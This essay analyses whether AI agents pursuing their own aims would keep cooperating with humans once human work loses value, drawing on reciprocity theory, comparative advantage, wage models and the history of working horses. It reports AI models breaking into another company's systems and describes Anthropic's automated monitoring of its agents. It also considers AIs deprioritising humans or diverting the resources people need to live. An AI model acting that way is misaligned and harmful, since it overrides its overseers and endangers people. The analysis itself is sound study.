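# Reciprocity between AI agents and humans when human contributions lose economic value

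## What does reciprocity require, and which human contributions are in question?

Reciprocity means helping another party in the expectation of getting help back. Biologists use the idea to explain why unrelated animals cooperate, and economists use it to explain why self-interested people keep promises that no court would enforce. Human work still has economic value in 2026, but AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, may one day do most work better and more cheaply than people can. Reciprocity bears on whether such agents, if they also had aims and resources of their own, would still have a reason to cooperate with humans whose work had lost most or all of its economic value.

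In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition among AI systems will tend to favour selfish ones. He also considers whether the mechanisms that lead animals and people to cooperate would protect humans, and he thinks reciprocity could do so only for a time. Helping someone takes effort that the helper could have spent on its own goals, so a rational agent helps for the sake of a return only if it expects the return to outweigh that effort. Reciprocity therefore "only makes sense for the period of time when humans can benefit AIs". Hendrycks grants that it might hold with AIs about as capable as a person. Once AIs are far more capable than anyone, he expects them to find little benefit in working with humans, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens. AIs could still gain by helping one another, so reciprocity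 might flourish among them but exclude humans.

This argument depends mostly on the step from "far more capable" to "little benefit", which Hendrycks asserts more than he derives. Economists' standard reply is comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is worse at everything. Hendrycks also concedes that reciprocators need not calculate, which weakens his conclusion a little. People return favours out of custom, inborn disposition or habit, and an AI that had learned such a habit might keep it for some time after it stopped being useful.

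### Favours, reputations and a shared future

Reciprocity can be direct or indirect. In direct reciprocity, the party who got the help returns it. A woman feeds her neighbour's cat in June because she will want her own plants watered in August. This needs repeated encounters, as Hendrycks notes, because a neighbour who moves away in July can't return the favour. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. A mechanic tells a tourist who will never drive through town again that her brakes are fine, and charges her nothing. He does this because people who hear about it will bring him their cars.

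Indirect reciprocity leaves open a possibility that Hendrycks doesn't discuss. The mechanic's return doesn't come from the tourist, so the tourist needs nothing to offer him. Humans with nothing to give could in principle be in the tourist's position, if AIs wanted the good opinion of parties who judged them by how they treated humans. But it's doubtful that this condition would hold. The mechanic's customers care how he repairs the tourist's brakes because they need their own brakes repaired, and it isn't obvious that one AI would see another's treatment of humans as a sign of how it would treat fellow AIs.

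Game theorists study direct reciprocity with repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again. For example, two farmers can each spend one day per season helping with the other's harvest, which saves the other three days of work. If they will only ever share one season, a selfish farmer refuses to help. He gains three days instead of two if his neighbour helps him, and he avoids losing a day if his neighbour doesn't. His neighbour reasons the same way, so neither helps, though each would have gained two days if both had.

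If the seasons instead continue with no fixed end, and each farmer helps for as long as the other has helped, a farmer who refuses this year saves one day but gives up a net gain of two days in every year that follows. He will still help even if he does not care about his neighbour at all, because of the relationship's continuation value, meaning the present value of what he expects from keeping it going. This value restrains him more when another season is more likely, when he cares more about later years, and when the help he gets is larger compared with the help he gives.

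It also depends on his outside option, the best he can do without this particular partner. If a third farmer down the road offers the same day's help on the same terms, he loses almost nothing by quarrelling with the first neighbour. This is why Hendrycks's remark about AIs reciprocating among themselves matters so much to his argument. Humans might remain useful, in that an AI would be better off with their help than with no help at all, but that wouldn't restrain an AI that could get the same help from another AI faster and with less trouble.

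The prospect of future interaction can lead selfish parties to cooperate. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, trace this idea in biology to Trivers in 1971 and to Axelrod and Hamilton in 1981. It doesn't require affection or even a mind, so it is a natural starting point for AI systems whose motives nobody can yet read with confidence.

### Work, assets and the power to impose costs

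Hendrycks writes of humans benefiting AIs but doesn't distinguish the ways they might do so. At least three are worth considering separately, because they may not all disappear together.

The most obvious contribution is work, such as translating, nursing, repairing a server or checking another party's figures. Another is assets, which are things a person owns and others want to use, such as land, machines, shares in a company or a legal claim to someone's future payments. A third is the power to make another party worse off, whether by suing it, taxing it, cutting its electricity or deleting its files. This power counts as a contribution because a party that could use it but refrains is giving the other side something of value, and can ask for something in exchange.

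A retired landlord shows that the three can exist separately. She may be too frail to work, but her tenants still pay rent because they want the flat and because a court would evict them if they stopped. Economists call someone who lives on income from property a rentier. If human work lost its value tomorrow, people would still own their property and shares the next day, and the courts and police would still exist. But people would lose some forms of power, such as the strike, which hurts an employer only because the employer needs the work. It is far less clear how long property and courts would last without valuable human work to support them.

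Ravens do no work that people want, hold no titles, and can't punish anyone for treating them badly. Humans facing very capable AIs would at first be in a different position, whatever happened to their wages, and to that extent the comparison assumes what it is meant to show. Hendrycks treats incentives and institutions separately from reciprocity and considers them more promising.

Lo and Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, list human contributions that include hardly any ordinary employment. In their model, humans reciprocate help from AI systems by restoring them after a failure or giving them more resources. They add that humans still have considerable influence over which AI systems get money, computers and a place in the market. Lo and Zhao expect that AI systems may learn to do the work of restoring failed systems themselves. But deciding which systems get computers depends on ownership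 and control, so an AI can't take over that decision merely by being better at making it.

Companies used this power in 2026. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that OpenAI had paused some training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But humans increasingly exercise such control through machines. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic monitor checks every action of Anthropic's internal agents before it takes effect. A second system reviews what the agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Anthropic's staff couldn't do this monitoring by hand, so although this power is distinct from the work humans do, it already depends partly on work done by AI.

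### What it means for work to lose its value

"Worthless" can mean several things, and arguments about human obsolescence often shift between these meanings. An example of a translator, with invented figures, shows the differences.

Suppose a translator finishes ten pages a day and an AI system finishes ten thousand, at least as well. Her work is now worth less than the AI's. Economists would say the AI has an absolute advantage, meaning it produces the same thing with fewer resources. People may still hire her, because there may be more to translate than the available machines can handle, or the machines may be more valuable in other work.

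Next suppose that running the AI to do her ten pages costs three dollars. No client will pay her more than that for the day, and food and a room cost her thirty, so her work is worth less than her subsistence. It still has a positive value, because a client who paid her two dollars would save a dollar. But she couldn't live on that pay unless she had savings, a pension or a relative to make up the difference.

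Finally, suppose that someone has to check her pages for mistakes, which costs four dollars. This is a transaction cost, the cost of arranging, supervising and checking an exchange. The client now loses a dollar even if she works for free, so her work is no longer worth anything to him.

"Economic obsolescence" could describe a translator who can't earn a living or one whom nobody would use even for free, and the two cases have very different consequences for reciprocity. Hendrycks's condition concerns the benefit to the AI. Work that earns three dollars a day meets it, if barely, provided that dealing with the human costs less than that. An AI could therefore still benefit from cooperating with humans who no longer earn enough to survive. Work fails the condition only when it costs more to use than it yields, and humans would then have to rely on assets, on power, or on an AI that would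 cooperate for nothing in return. Hendrycks says that humans would have "not much" to offer, which is compatible with either case.

### Human work in 2026

None of these conditions describes human work in general today. The best evidence of a loss in value concerns young people in particular jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow employment up to June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

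The 19% measures how far employment in the exposed group has fallen relative to the less exposed group, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Since November 2022, employment has fallen by about 11% in the exposed group and grown by about 10% in the less exposed group, and 89 divided by 110 is 0.81. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer beginners, with little change in how many they let go. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to support their own work.

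Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But the pattern remains when they exclude technology firms or control for remote work and interest rates. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

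In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official American unemployment rate, and compared June, July and August with the same months in earlier years because this group's unemployment runs nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. The rate also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without a degree. Including those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

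The two findings can both be right. If a graduate doesn't get a programming job and works in a hospital instead, the gap in the payroll data widens, but the household survey still counts her as employed. Fairlie and Wu's result also doesn't rule out an effect too small for their survey to detect. Together, the studies suggest that employers may now prefer AI to a beginner for some entry-level tasks, which is the mildest of the translator's troubles. They show no sign of pay falling towards subsistence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found the adjustment in employment, not in base pay. The evidence on pay is weaker than it looks, though, because people who aren't hired have no wage to record.

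Machines have taken over most visibly in AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included an index of how much of the company's research and development its model, Claude, carries out. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work by this measure, up from under 1% in February, which means it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

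The 26% figure may be unreliable because Anthropic was measuring itself. Claude models both studied how the sampled tasks were done and rated how automated they were, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check in November. It judged that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

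Even taken at face value, the index measures how much of the work Claude leads and does not measure the economic value of what the humans still do. A researcher who used to run one experiment a week and now supervises twenty has handed over most of the labour, but an hour of her attention may well be worth more to Anthropic than before.

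## Does comparative advantage guarantee that trading with humans stays worthwhile?

Economists' standard reply to Hendrycks is comparative advantage, which comes from an argument David Ricardo published in 1817. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal both gain by trading cloth for wine, even though Portugal needs less labour to make either. A party has a comparative advantage in a product when it gives up less of other things to make that product than its partner would.

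Ricardo's argument is valid, and it refutes the simple view that an AI would have no use for anyone it outperforms. But it guarantees much less than people tend to hope. While the argument still holds, an AI's gain from trading with humans can fall to a few seconds of its time, or to nothing, and human pay can fall below what people need to live on.

### Widgets and reports

Suppose a human can make either one widget or one report in an hour, and an AI can make either 100 widgets or 1,000 reports. The AI has an absolute advantage in both. But the AI gives up ten reports for each widget it makes, while the human gives up only one. The reports given up are the widget's opportunity cost. Because this cost is lower for the human, the human should make widgets, and the AI should write reports and buy widgets from the human.

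Any price between one and ten reports per widget leaves both better off. At a price of five, the human gets five reports for an hour's work instead of the one he could have written himself. The AI spends 18 seconds writing those five reports and gets a widget that would have taken it 36 seconds to make.

Together the AI and the human gain nine reports per hour of human work, and the price determines how they split them. If the price is barely above one, nearly all of the gain goes to the AI, which could have written nine reports in about 32 seconds. So if the AI has to spend longer than that explaining the order, checking the widget and chasing a late delivery, no price will make both sides want to trade. Human managers usually spend more time than that supervising an hour of an employee's work.

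The gain, measured in the AI's time, also shrinks as the AI improves. Suppose its successor is ten times faster at both jobs. Making a widget still takes it as long as writing ten reports, so the human's comparative advantage is unchanged and the gain is still nine reports, but the new AI can write those in about three seconds. Even if only its report-writing improves, buying a widget can never save the AI more time than making one would take.

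If the AI were exactly a hundred times faster at both jobs, there would be nothing to gain from trade, since each party would give up one report to make a widget. In an economy with thousands of products, the AI's speed advantage is unlikely to be exactly the same for all of them, so some comparative advantage will nearly always exist, though that doesn't establish how much it is worth.

### What Ricardo took for granted

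Ricardo assumed that exchange is voluntary. The human in the example won't accept less than one report in exchange because he can always refuse and write the report himself. This assumes he keeps his desk, his food and his freedom to refuse. An AI able to take what it wanted wouldn't have to offer him anything in return.

Ricardo also treated the number of workers on each side as given. Portugal couldn't create more workers whenever wine was profitable. An hour of the AI's time has a high opportunity cost in the example only because there is one AI with other work to do. If its owner can start a second copy, making a widget means paying for another 36 seconds of computing instead of giving up ten reports. The textbook argument also assumes zero transaction costs, and the 32-second limit shows that this simplification matters much more than usual when one party is this fast.

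Even when all these assumptions hold, the wage could be almost anything. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough calories. If a human needs to earn the equivalent of twelve reports an hour to eat, and the best possible price is ten, he is better off trading but still starves. The fate of working horses is the usual illustration. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle does not determine how many jobs there would be or who would get the gains.

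*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* goes further, arguing that the model's simplifying assumptions break down in a world of very capable AI. The argument is right about copying and transaction costs, but critics can accept the theorem in full and still point out how little it guarantees.

### The cost of a replacement as a ceiling on pay

If an AI could do a translator's day of work for three dollars, her clients would pay her no more than that. For any job that an AI can do as well as a person, the wage can't exceed the amount of computing the job takes multiplied by the price of computing.

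Suppose an AI running on one chip can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in a thousandth of an hour. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the AI's work costs $0.002, and the bookkeeper can't charge more than that for her hour. If chips rent for $20,000 an hour, the same work costs $20, and she can charge up to $20, even though neither she nor the AI has changed in ability. She may earn less than this limit if enough other bookkeepers want the work.

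The same arithmetic shows how Ricardo's theorem can hold while wages collapse. If the AI that makes widgets and reports runs on a single $2 chip, a widget costs two cents and a report costs a fifth of a cent. The human can then earn at most two cents an hour, which is not enough to buy lunch. He still gains from trade, as the theorem predicts, because two cents buys ten reports, ten times what he could write alone.

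In *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) derives this ceiling formally and estimates it in dollars. The ceiling is the hourly rent of a chip, times the chip-hours an AI agent needs for an hour's worth of work, times the human's productivity relative to the agent's. Renting an H100, a chip widely used for AI, cost between $2 and $5 an hour in 2024. Zhu assumes that one of the most capable models needs one chip-hour to produce what a senior knowledge worker does in an hour, and that a small model needs a twentieth of a chip-hour for a simple task. The ceilings range from $0.05 an hour, for simple tasks where the agent is twice as productive, to $10 an hour, for hard tasks where chips are expensive and the human is twice as productive.

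Zhu offers these numbers as an illustration, and they plainly don't match what knowledge workers earn in 2026. The ceiling applies only where an agent can fully replace a person. Professional pay is far above $10, which is some evidence that employers don't yet think agents can do this in most jobs, although pay also adjusts slowly. The productivity figures are the weakest part, because they draw on studies of how much faster people work with an AI assistant, and those studies are a poor guide to how much agent labour it would take to replace them.

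### Would computing power stay scarce?

The ceiling could still be high if computing power were expensive enough. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) bases the best-known optimistic argument on this possibility in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task. But AI runs on computing power, which is limited at any given time, and human brains don't use any.

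In Smith's example, a given amount of computing power can produce either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. The AI's owner still does better to use it for engineering and leave the patient to the human doctor, who is five times worse at the job but has nothing so valuable to do instead. Smith adds that if AI makes society vastly richer, patients may pay that doctor far more than they do today.

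But people can make more chips. If a chip earned $20,000 an hour, manufacturers would build as many as they could, and the rent would fall towards the cost of making and running one. The $20 ceiling on the bookkeeper's pay would fall with it. Copying a trained model onto a new chip costs next to nothing, so the supply of AI workers would grow as fast as the supply of chips. Better software would also lower the ceiling, even if chip prices stayed the same, by doing her job in less than 3.6 seconds.

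Smith argues that no amount of abundance can make comparative advantage irrelevant. He concludes that AI's opportunity cost rises without limit, because more AI makes people richer and their extra spending bids up the value of its best uses. The first claim is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. More chips increase both the demand for what chips produce and the supply of it, and once the best uses have enough chips, the next chip goes to a less valuable use. Engineering may be worth $2,000 when there are few AI engineers and $2 when there are billions. Comparative advantage doesn't determine which effect is larger.

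Smith is more cautious than his critics often suggest. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain, and that they depend on a constraint that limits AI but not people. Energy is not such a constraint, because people need it too. If energy were the only thing restricting the number of chips, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks chip factories are the tighter constraint, since by one rule of thumb their cost doubles every four years. His optimism also depends partly on politics, because he expects most governments to step in before people starve, and he now favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

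A 2026 article on the economics website Econlib argues that physical limits will keep computing power scarce. It gives the spacing of transistor gates in today's chips as about 48 nanometres and the smallest possible gate as 0.34, and concludes that density can improve by a factor of only about 140. But this is a ratio of lengths, and transistors can shrink in two dimensions, which would allow a factor of nearly 20,000. The article also reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Chips didn't shrink nearly that much in two years, so most of the fall must have come from other improvements, and the size of an atom limits only one of several ways to make AI cheaper.

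### When copies outrun land and machines

Barnett, who wrote for Epoch AI, makes the pessimistic case without relying on the price of chips. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. Each copy then has the same effect on the labour market as another worker. His model is a standard one in economics:

$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

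*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land or anything else that nobody can produce more of. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, so the wage falls as labour grows relative to everything else.

With invented but plausible exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the wage drops by about 94% if AGI multiplies labour by a thousand and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage drops by only half, and technology that doubled productivity would restore it. The danger is therefore severe if AIs multiply much faster than the factories and roads they work with, but wages fall slowly if only land is scarce.

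Barnett thinks wages might hold up or rise for many years after AGI, because AIs would also speed up invention. He doesn't expect this to last, because technology must have some limit. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After progress slows, he expects more copies of AIs to push wages down. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the remaining workers became more valuable. AIs that need less to run than a human needs to live would remove that floor.

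He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He calls these figures guesses, and they don't come from the model. He also says he is predicting wages, not welfare, since people might live well on dividends, public benefits or charity.

### An economy that wouldn't miss human workers

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo gives the most complete account of where wages would settle. He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do any job, and that computing power grows without limit. He then distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must have more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could hold constant. Bottleneck work includes producing energy or food, and supplementary work includes arts and crafts or hospitality.

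AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Restrepo's explanation of why this doesn't violate Ricardo's principle is the most useful part of the paper. If only humans made some essential product, the economy would soon have too much of everything else, because the number of chips grows faster than the number of humans. So AI has to make the essential product too. Ricardo's principle never required both sides to specialise, and when one side is big enough, it makes both goods and sets the price.

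In the widget example, suppose the AI economy comes to need a million widgets an hour and all the humans together can make only a thousand. AIs have to make the other 999,000. A widget then sells for ten reports, which is what an AI gives up to make one, and humans get that price too. This is the best price in Ricardo's range for the humans, who receive the entire gain from trade. The AIs gain nothing, because they could make the humans' thousand widgets themselves by giving up the same number of reports they trade for them.

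Restrepo's long-run equation has the same property. Leaving aside supplementary work that AI doesn't do, output is proportional to the sum of the economy's computing power and the computing power it would take to replace its human workers. Each worker earns the value of the computing power her work saves. So if everyone stopped working, output would fall by exactly the amount of their wages, and the owners of the computers would be as rich as before. Restrepo has human owners in mind, but if the owners were AIs with their own aims, they would be indifferent to whether humans worked, and even the smallest transaction cost would give them a reason not to hire humans. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the hope that an AGI would trade even with creatures as weak as ants, because its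 time is always worth something. The paper does formalize that hope, but in its model the AGI doesn't profit from the trade.

In this model, wages level off above zero while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, the real price of computing power falls before settling at a constant level, contrary to Smith's expectation that it would keep rising.

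Restrepo illustrates human work's shrinking share of the economy with estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ but might one day reach 10⁵⁴. At 10⁵⁴, that share would be negligible. This could be a long way off, because by the same estimates eight billion brains could perform nearly 10²⁸ operations a second, millions of times what today's computers can do. It would come much sooner if replacing a worker takes less computing than simulating the worker's whole brain, as is probably true for bookkeeping.

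Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. A representative group of them could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would stay only if they earned at least that much. But farmers in that zone would need land, and if AI companies have bid up its price, the farmers can't simply go back to farming as before. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if anything besides computing power and human skill is scarce, but he thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

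Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, think workers are much less certain to benefit. Restrepo compares against a world without automation, but today's workers already use many machines, and moving from partial to full automation could still leave them worse off. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing as he assumes. Annual improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52% in the years around 2000 to 4% between 2015 and 2018, although the chips that run AI have kept improving for longer. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Slower growth would delay Restrepo's long run, perhaps by a lot, and human work would keep its value in the meantime.

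Wages might also move abruptly toward their long-run level. Restrepo finds that they adjust gradually if computing power is the constraint, but can change suddenly if the constraint is know-how, because a worker loses her premium as soon as her last irreplaceable skill can be replaced. Smith reports a similar result from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which people earn a great deal until machines take over the last task, and then wages collapse, though not to zero.

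### People and machines as complements

The wage ceiling applies to people AI can replace. Optimists mostly think that AI will not replace people completely, and that it will raise the value of whatever they still do. The Econlib article compares AI to a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire who is better than his apprentice at everything, but leaves the bobbins to the apprentice because his own time is better spent at the loom. The article also uses radiology as an example. Algorithms now read chest X-rays better than radiologists do, but radiologists still talk to patients, consult other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment.

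The weaver example illustrates Ricardo's principle only if there is one master and one loom. If the master could be copied, the apprentice's work would be at risk. Radiology is a better example because it suggests that a job involves more than the task on which people compare humans with machines. But this is a claim about what AI can't yet do well, and comparative advantage adds nothing to it.

Economists measure replaceability with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily employers swap one input for another when their relative cost changes. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share of income when this elasticity is above one and increases it when the elasticity is below one. Wages fall only above a higher threshold, so between the two thresholds more AI raises wages but reduces labour's share. The paper's baseline estimate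 lies in this range. Because the paper models AI as a partial substitute for labour, its results are informative about the next stage of automation but much less so about AGI.

History also supports the optimists. Machines have taken over most of what people did for a living in 1800, but labour still receives around half of national income. Zhu, however, cites several studies that find labour's share has declined in recent decades. Each wave of automation made people richer, and they spent the money on things that still needed workers. Low-skilled labour also did not become worthless when population growth and cheap transport put low-skilled workers in the same market as millions of more capable people. But those more capable people were scarce. Nobody could quickly produce another thousand surgeons, so surgeons left plenty of work for others.

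*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) makes this difference central to its model. People earn a premium for their skill while its supply is fixed, but lose that premium when firms can copy equivalent skill for the price of computing. The paper also shows why people might stay economically valuable for longer than tests of individual ability suggest. In its worked example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and weakness in either skill limits a firm's output. A coder working alone has an overall competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers reaches 5, and each coder's pay nearly triples. Adding coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but help the others work together, raises output again, and the coordinators earn more than three times what they could alone.

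A team like this can beat copies of an AI that is more capable than the average person, because the copies share the same weaknesses. This is a reason to distrust forecasts based on head-to-head tests. The argument fails if AIs become better than every human at every skill, including coordination. Imas and colleagues also describe their results as scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

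### Work that people value because a person did it

Some work may be impossible to replace at any price because the customer is paying for a human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators come to see. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. If people spend much of their new wealth on these, wages could rise well above the cost of computing, because computing can't supply the human involvement they want.

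Restrepo doubts that this preference is as firm as people think. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI worked as well as a team of the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He also asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because the machine lacked a human touch. In his view, enough computing power can make up for the missing human, though it may cost too much to be practical.

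Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference with real money in *Creative destruction*. Participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI designed other games alone. Consumers in the first study then said how much they would pay to play each game instead of the plain version it was based on. On average they offered $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the humans'. In a later study, professional designers also did worse than the AI, though they had expected to beat it comfortably.

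Telling consumers who had designed a game had no detectable effect on how much more they valued the AI's games than human-designed ones. Across the studies, the gap was 6.8 cents when consumers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. Consumers couldn't identify the AI's games on their own. They gave those games a 59% chance of being human work, and human-designed games a 58% chance.

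This is good evidence that a "made by a human" label won't rescue mediocre products, but weaker evidence about the relational sector as a whole. The games took about a minute to play and came from strangers, and an AI had written the code for all of them. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work: work valued for where it came from, such as art; work valued for a person's presence, such as therapy; and work that needs someone to take responsibility, such as signing off a medical decision. The experiment tested something close to the first kind and did not test work valued for a person's presence, such as nursing. The demand for responsible humans also rests on laws that require them, and would last only as long as those laws.

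But the people who would pay extra for a human singer at a wedding are other humans. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* predicts that after full automation most of their money would come from investments or redistribution, even if wages stayed high. This spending could keep a great many people in well-paid work, but it would be trade among humans. An AI with its own aims has no obvious reason to care whether the singer is human. It would trade with the singer and her customers only if they had something else it wanted, such as the assets that paid for the wedding.

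## What happened to working horses, and how far does the comparison hold?

The working horse is the usual example of a useful worker whose labour stopped being worth the cost of keeping it. For thousands of years horses carried soldiers, pulled ploughs and hauled goods, and new inventions mostly created more work for them. Engines then took over nearly all of that work in about forty years, and comparative advantage didn't prevent it. Whether the same could happen to people depends on why horses lost their work and how many of their disadvantages people share.

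### How many horses there were

Most of the figures people cite are American, and they differ because they cover different animals. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the peak at 26.7 million horses and mules on farms in 1918, including foals. The number of working-age animals, three years or older, peaked at 20.7 million in 1923. Another 3.45 million horses and mules were kept outside farms in 1910, many in cities and mines, but that number had fallen to 380,000 by 1925. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, gives a higher peak of 27.3 million for 1920, probably because he adds these animals to the farm count.

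The number of horses and mules in the United States fell 88% between 1915 and 1960, from 26.5 million to 3.1 million (Kilby, 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). It reached its low point around 1960.

Numbers have recovered somewhat since then if horses kept off farms are included. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* estimates that the United States has 6.65 million horses. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* found only 2.4 million horses and ponies, plus about 258,000 mules, burros and donkeys, but it covers working farms and misses most riding stables and backyard owners. The farm census is closer in definition to the 1918 figure, and by that measure numbers have not recovered. The horses it misses did not return to their old work. In the Horse Council's study, traditional working horses have an economic impact of $6.4 billion, compared with about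 $37 billion each for racing, competition and recreation.

### Why railways helped horses and tractors didn't

Railways replaced horses on some routes but increased the demand for them overall. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 the new railway had left only one, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the comparison between horses and workers. But the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Because trains were cheap, people sent far more goods, which horses still had to carry from the station to the shop. Canals had a similar effect. A horse can pull about 50 times as much in a barge as in a cart, so some observers expected canals to need far fewer horses, but traffic grew so much that overall demand for horses held steady or rose.

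The tractor had no such effect, though this took decades to become clear. Olmstead and Rhode describe the first petrol tractors as huge machines that could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. A seller assured farmers in a 1915 booklet that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. The Farmall, a tractor that could weed between the rows, went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres made tractors better at hauling in the 1930s. Tractors supplied about 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960.

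Farms had more than four times as much pulling power in 1960 as in 1910, but the increase came from tractors, not horses. Growing demand for a service helps a worker only if the worker is still a sensible way to provide it. The horse is therefore a good counterexample to the common argument that human work is safe because human wants have no limit.

The sales booklet was right, in a sense. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that about a third of American farms still worked horses or mules in 1956, mainly with light equipment such as planters and cultivators. Comparative advantage predicts this, since horses were least inferior to tractors at light jobs. But two-thirds of those farms used their animals on fewer than ten days that year, which was little reason to feed them all year.

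### From Leontief to superintelligence

The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between horses and human workers famous. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* dates one version to 1966, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), quote another from 1983. Leontief expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as the role of horses was "first diminished and then eliminated".

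In 1982 this looked plausible. American unemployment had passed 10%, and Leontief saw it rising from one business cycle to the next. Unemployment then fell and has mostly stayed far below 10%. Median real wages did not fall as he feared, though they have barely risen since 1979.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* attributes the failure of Leontief's forecast to the same two things that had protected horses from canals and railways. Cheaper production increased demand, and machines that took over one task created others nearby. The essay's best point is that these protections worked for centuries and then stopped, because the combustion engine could replace horses in almost every task at once. In 1900, someone could have cited a long list of failed predictions about the end of the horse. So Leontief's failed forecast is evidence that the computers of his day resembled railways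 more than tractors, but weak evidence about a machine that could do nearly everything people do.

Economists who dismiss the analogy often skip this point. In 2015 Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued that comparative advantage would probably leave most workers with useful tasks. Brad DeLong replied in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* that he wished they had discussed "peak horse".

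The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in his 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms* that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has since applied the analogy to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He argues in a working paper that neither trade based on comparative advantage nor competition among superintelligences would be likely to protect humans.

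Lowenstein's argument rests on opportunity cost. Keeping something alive uses resources, and an owner who neither needs it nor values it for its own sake gives up whatever else those resources could have produced. People were fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed them. An AI with its own goals could leave humans too little to live on without disliking them, if it wanted the resources for something else.

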